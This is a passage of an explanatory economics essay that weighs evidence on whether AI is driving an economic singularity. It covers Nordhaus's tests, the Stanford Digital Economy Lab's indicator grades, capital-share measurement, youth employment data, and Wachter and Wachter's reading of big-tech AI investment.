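The Stanford Digital Economy Lab kept three of Nordhaus's six tests: productivity growth, the capital share, and information capital's share of all capital. It dropped the test of σ because economists cannot produce consistent estimates quickly enough for a monthly tracker, and the test for uncounted productivity because no regular data exist. It left out the capital–output ratio because a singularity could push the ratio either up or down.

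Several indicators are new. Output and output per hour should grow faster if machines take over production. Energy use should also rise, because large numbers of machines need a lot of power even if each becomes more efficient. Real interest rates should rise because people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save. Machines that earn high returns would also push rates up.

The most unusual indicator is the network-adjusted capital share, the fraction of a product's price that goes to owners of capital at the company selling it and all its suppliers. Suppose a company sells a server for $1,000. It pays $200 to its workers, keeps $200 for the owners of its machines and buildings, and spends $600 on chips. The chip maker pays $150 of that to workers and keeps $450 for owners. For the server maker alone, capital's share is $200 of the $400 left after buying chips, or 50 percent.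 Across the whole supply chain, it is $650 of the $1,000, or 65 percent. If the share for a machine reached 100 percent, machines could make more machines without any paid labour, as happens at the end of Nordhaus's simulation.

The lab graded its 12 indicators as follows on 1 July 2026:

| Evidence | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital share of income; software and research as a share of business capital |
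| Mild | Real interest rates; information equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and research; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, TFP and labour productivity; network-adjusted capital share in electronics; highest network-adjusted capital share in any industry; growth in energy use |

None of the indicators counted as contradictory evidence. The lab saw no decisive sign of a transformation.

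The grades had barely changed since the spring. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) lists two strong, three mild and seven neutral grades for May. The lab graded real interest rates neutral in the first version of the tracker and mild by July, but described them both times as "elevated but not decisively outside of the historical distribution."

The neutral grades matter most for the question of steady growth because they include all three measures of economic or productivity growth. The recent pickup in productivity has not been large enough to change them. Federal Reserve staff also conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) that AI's effect on total productivity has been small so far. They think the pickup probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI.

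### Why an old trend can count as strong evidence

According to the lab, the capital share "continues its historical upward trend". The lab grades this as strong evidence of something new, even though the trend is old, because of how it decides what would be normal.

The lab fits a straight trend to each indicator, usually from 1997 to 2019, and measures how much the indicator fluctuates around it. It then simulates where the indicator could be today if the trend had stopped in 2010 and only the usual fluctuations had continued. The lab grades an indicator as strong if it is higher than 95 percent of the simulated values, mild if it is higher than 80 percent, and contradictory if it is in the bottom 20 percent.

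Suppose a share starts at 30 percent in 1997 and rises by half a percentage point every year, reaching 36.5 percent in 2010 and 44.5 percent in 2026. If it normally fluctuates by about two points, the 2026 figure is far above the 36.5 percent that the lab uses for comparison, so the evidence is strong. But a forecaster who extended the old trend would have expected exactly 44.5 percent.

The lab chose this method because capital's share has to keep rising for a long time to get near 100 percent, so a continuing rise fits the prediction better than one that stops. The method also makes it harder for an indicator that had been falling to count as evidence. Information equipment, for example, lost share between 2000 and 2015, so it had to return to roughly its level of the early 2000s to count.

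But a strong grade does not mean that the trend has accelerated or that AI caused it. In Nordhaus's data, the capital share had been rising since about 2000, more than 20 years before ChatGPT. The threshold for the grade is also fairly low. If all 12 indicators had been flat since 2010 apart from random fluctuations, two or three of them would probably still show mild or strong evidence. Six did so in July, which is more than chance would explain, but three of those six measure the same shift towards software and information equipment.

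### Signs that could point either way

Turning a theory into a test can be difficult, and the capital–output ratio is an example. The lab argues that some kinds of capital might multiply before automation raises output much, which would raise the ratio. Later, each machine would produce more and more, which would lower it.

In Nordhaus's equations, the ratio of capital to output can rise or fall, depending on how capital is measured. If capital includes improvements in quality, the ratio rises until machines do nearly all the work, then levels off. If capital means only what people spent on building it, the ratio eventually falls, because machines keep getting better. Nordhaus used quality-adjusted figures, for which his model predicts a rise at this stage. The negative result therefore counts against his model, but not against every path to faster growth.

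Interest rates are even more ambiguous. The lab expects them to rise before a singularity, whereas Nordhaus wrote that they would fall to zero. His equations seem to support the lab's view, because they show output per unit of capital growing without limit. Rates can also rise for ordinary reasons, such as heavy government borrowing, so the mild grade is weak evidence.

The wage test has a similar problem. Wages grow extremely fast in Nordhaus's simulation but can fall in Trammell and Korinek's models, so slow wage growth could mean that automation is having little effect or that it is replacing workers.

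### Other reasons for a rising capital share

Apart from the measures of information capital, the capital share is the only indicator that Nordhaus counted as positive and that the lab grades as strong evidence. Nordhaus interpreted it cautiously. His figure counts all income except employees' pay, including depreciation, mineral royalties, and the earnings of self-employed people, which are partly pay for their work. Some economists attribute much of the increase to housing or measurement errors. Higher profit margins would also raise the share, even if firms replaced no workers.

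A more basic problem is that Nordhaus's model counts only information capital as capital and treats every other input as labour. An increase in rents would raise the capital share in his data but has nothing to do with the model. The share of income that goes to information technology is a closer measure. Jones and Tonetti estimate that this share has fallen since the late 1990s, though their estimate leaves out much of software. On that measure, one of Nordhaus's two positive results would have been negative.

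The network-adjusted shares lead to a similar conclusion. If machines were starting to reproduce themselves with less human labour, the electronics industry would be a likely place to see it first. The lab finds that the share in electronics has been flat or has fallen slightly, and that the highest share in any industry is below its peak from earlier this century. These findings are evidence that the process Nordhaus described had not begun by mid-2026, and they are stronger evidence than the total capital share.

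The total share has also risen no faster than he projected. In the figures that Jones and Tonetti use for private business, it rose from 33 percent in 2000 to 42 percent in 2023, or about 0.4 percentage points a year. At that rate, it would reach 80 percent in about 2120.

### Straight lines and thresholds

Nordhaus called his projections "a primitive exercise". He extended trends in a straight line, which assumes that they will not speed up, but the theory he was testing is about acceleration.

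This is a smaller problem for the capital share than it appears. Suppose Nordhaus's model starts with a capital share of 40 percent that is rising by 0.47 percentage points a year, as in his data, and σ stays at 1.25. The share then takes roughly 75 years to reach 80 percent, compared with 85 years if it kept rising at the initial rate. The difference is small because a share cannot exceed 100 percent, so its rise slows again as it nears that limit, even while output growth accelerates.

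The projection would be much less accurate if σ jumped once machines could do the remaining jobs. One commenter in an online discussion of Nordhaus's paper made this objection, arguing that the effect of crossing such a threshold would be "almost by definition invisible in present data".

Nordhaus's revised draft contains an example that supports the commenter. If an airline needs one pilot per plane instead of two, each pilot produces twice as much. If planes need no pilots, the number of pilots no longer limits how many planes can fly. Flight statistics from the two-pilot and one-pilot years would not show when planes will stop needing pilots altogether.

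The commenter's objection is valid but limited. The tests can show that a gradual singularity of the kind Nordhaus modelled is not under way, but they cannot rule out a sudden one. Robin Hanson drew a similar distinction on Overcoming Bias. He accepted that the data contradict Nordhaus's model and asked whether anyone could find a simple singularity model that fits them better. Growth has also accelerated over the very long run, as Davidson describes, so a steady rate need not last.

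In *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum discussion of the tests, one participant argued that present trends still matter because periods of acceleration tend to persist, as do periods of stagnation. The lack of acceleration in recent decades is therefore a reason to move the dates in forecasts based on the very long run later, by perhaps 20 to 40 years. The participant put the chance of a singularity by 2100 below 50 percent on economic evidence alone, but still thought one could plausibly happen soon. They also thought Nordhaus relied on too little data, from too short a period.

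Another reply is that a threshold may be visible in narrower data before it affects national totals. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab also tracks employment at 25,000 American firms. Between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and April 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 3.8 percent a year in the occupations most exposed to AI and rose by 2.0 percent a year in the least exposed. Among workers of all ages, employment grew by 1.1 percent a year in the most exposed occupations and 2.0 percent in the least exposed. Young workers made up only 7.4 percent of the total, so a large change in their employment barely affects the overall figures.

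Economists disagree about whether AI caused this difference. One study that the lab cites finds a similar decline in the hiring of junior staff but attributes it to remote work. Even if AI is the cause, the figures show that it can replace some beginners, which is far from replacing workers in general.

### What investment in AI implies

Investment is a different kind of warning sign, because firms spend money before they receive the benefits. If they expect AI to become much more productive, they should be building data centres now, even while economic growth is normal. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) use investment to estimate how much growth the largest technology companies expect.

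They add up the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle:

| | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending | $155 billion | $226 billion | $381 billion | $755 billion | $1,090 billion |
| Compared with American GDP | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 3.4% |

Investment by telecommunications companies peaked at about 1.5 percent of GDP in the late 1990s. The five companies would lose enormous sums if their profits did not grow to match such spending. Wachter and Wachter therefore assume that the companies expect to break even on the last dollar they invest, and calculate how productive AI would have to be for that to happen.

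In Wachter and Wachter's model, the best amount of capital for a firm is proportional to its productivity. Suppose a company has 100 servers and replaces 10 of them each year. If its productivity suddenly rises by a factor of 2.7, it will want 270 servers. To get there in four years, it has to buy more than 40 additional servers a year on top of its replacements, so its yearly purchases rise at least fivefold. Investment can therefore rise much more than productivity. Wachter and Wachter calculate that the spending estimated for 2027 would make sense if productivity in the AI sector rose by a factor of about 2.7.

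This one jump would add about 5 percentage points to American GDP by 2030. By contrast, the economist Daron Acemoglu started from the tasks AI can do and estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity (TFP) by about 0.7 percent over ten years.

They then allow for further jumps of the same size, with a 50 percent chance of one in each of two years. In their most extreme scenario, which they call the singularity, GDP in 2030 is 58 percentage points higher than otherwise according to the paper's abstract, or about 40 points higher according to its introduction. Spread over four years, that is 12 or 9 percentage points of extra growth a year. Average growth would still be below Nordhaus's threshold of 20 percent, though growth could exceed it in a single year if a jump came all at once.

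Wachter and Wachter use stock prices to infer a 4 percent chance of another jump in each year after 2030. A 2.7-fold jump is a rise of 170 percent, and 4 percent of 170 is 6.8, close to the long-run growth rate of about 7 percent a year that they expect. This rate is an average over many years without a jump and a few in which productivity nearly triples, so growth in a typical year would be below 7 percent.

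The calculation measures what companies appear to expect, and those expectations may be wrong. Telecommunications companies also expected high returns in the 1990s, and several of the largest later went bankrupt. Some companies may be investing mainly because they fear losing customers to a rival. Each could then have a good reason to spend even if the companies together earned too little to justify the investment.

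The spending figures also overstate how much new computing equipment the money buys. They include some warehouses and offices, and they cover the whole world, although the table compares them with American GDP. Wachter and Wachter do not adjust the dollar amounts for inflation, because general inflation over 2024–27 is only around 8 to 12 percent. But memory chips, which make up much of this spending, have become several times more expensive. That companies are willing to pay these prices suggests they expect high returns, but their stock of equipment will grow less than their spending.

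Another weakness is how the model treats the rest of the economy. If AI and physical production depend on each other, as the weak-link view holds, additional AI will add less and less value until physical production catches up. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge this possibility but include it only indirectly, as uncertainty about whether further jumps will occur.

One advantage of their forecast is that people can check it soon. In their scenarios, AI makes up 8 to 39 percent of the economy by 2030. In Jones and Tonetti's figures, information technology's share of income never rose above about 4 percent, even at the height of the 1990s boom. If AI's share is still that small in 2030, the companies will have expected too much, or at least expected it too early.
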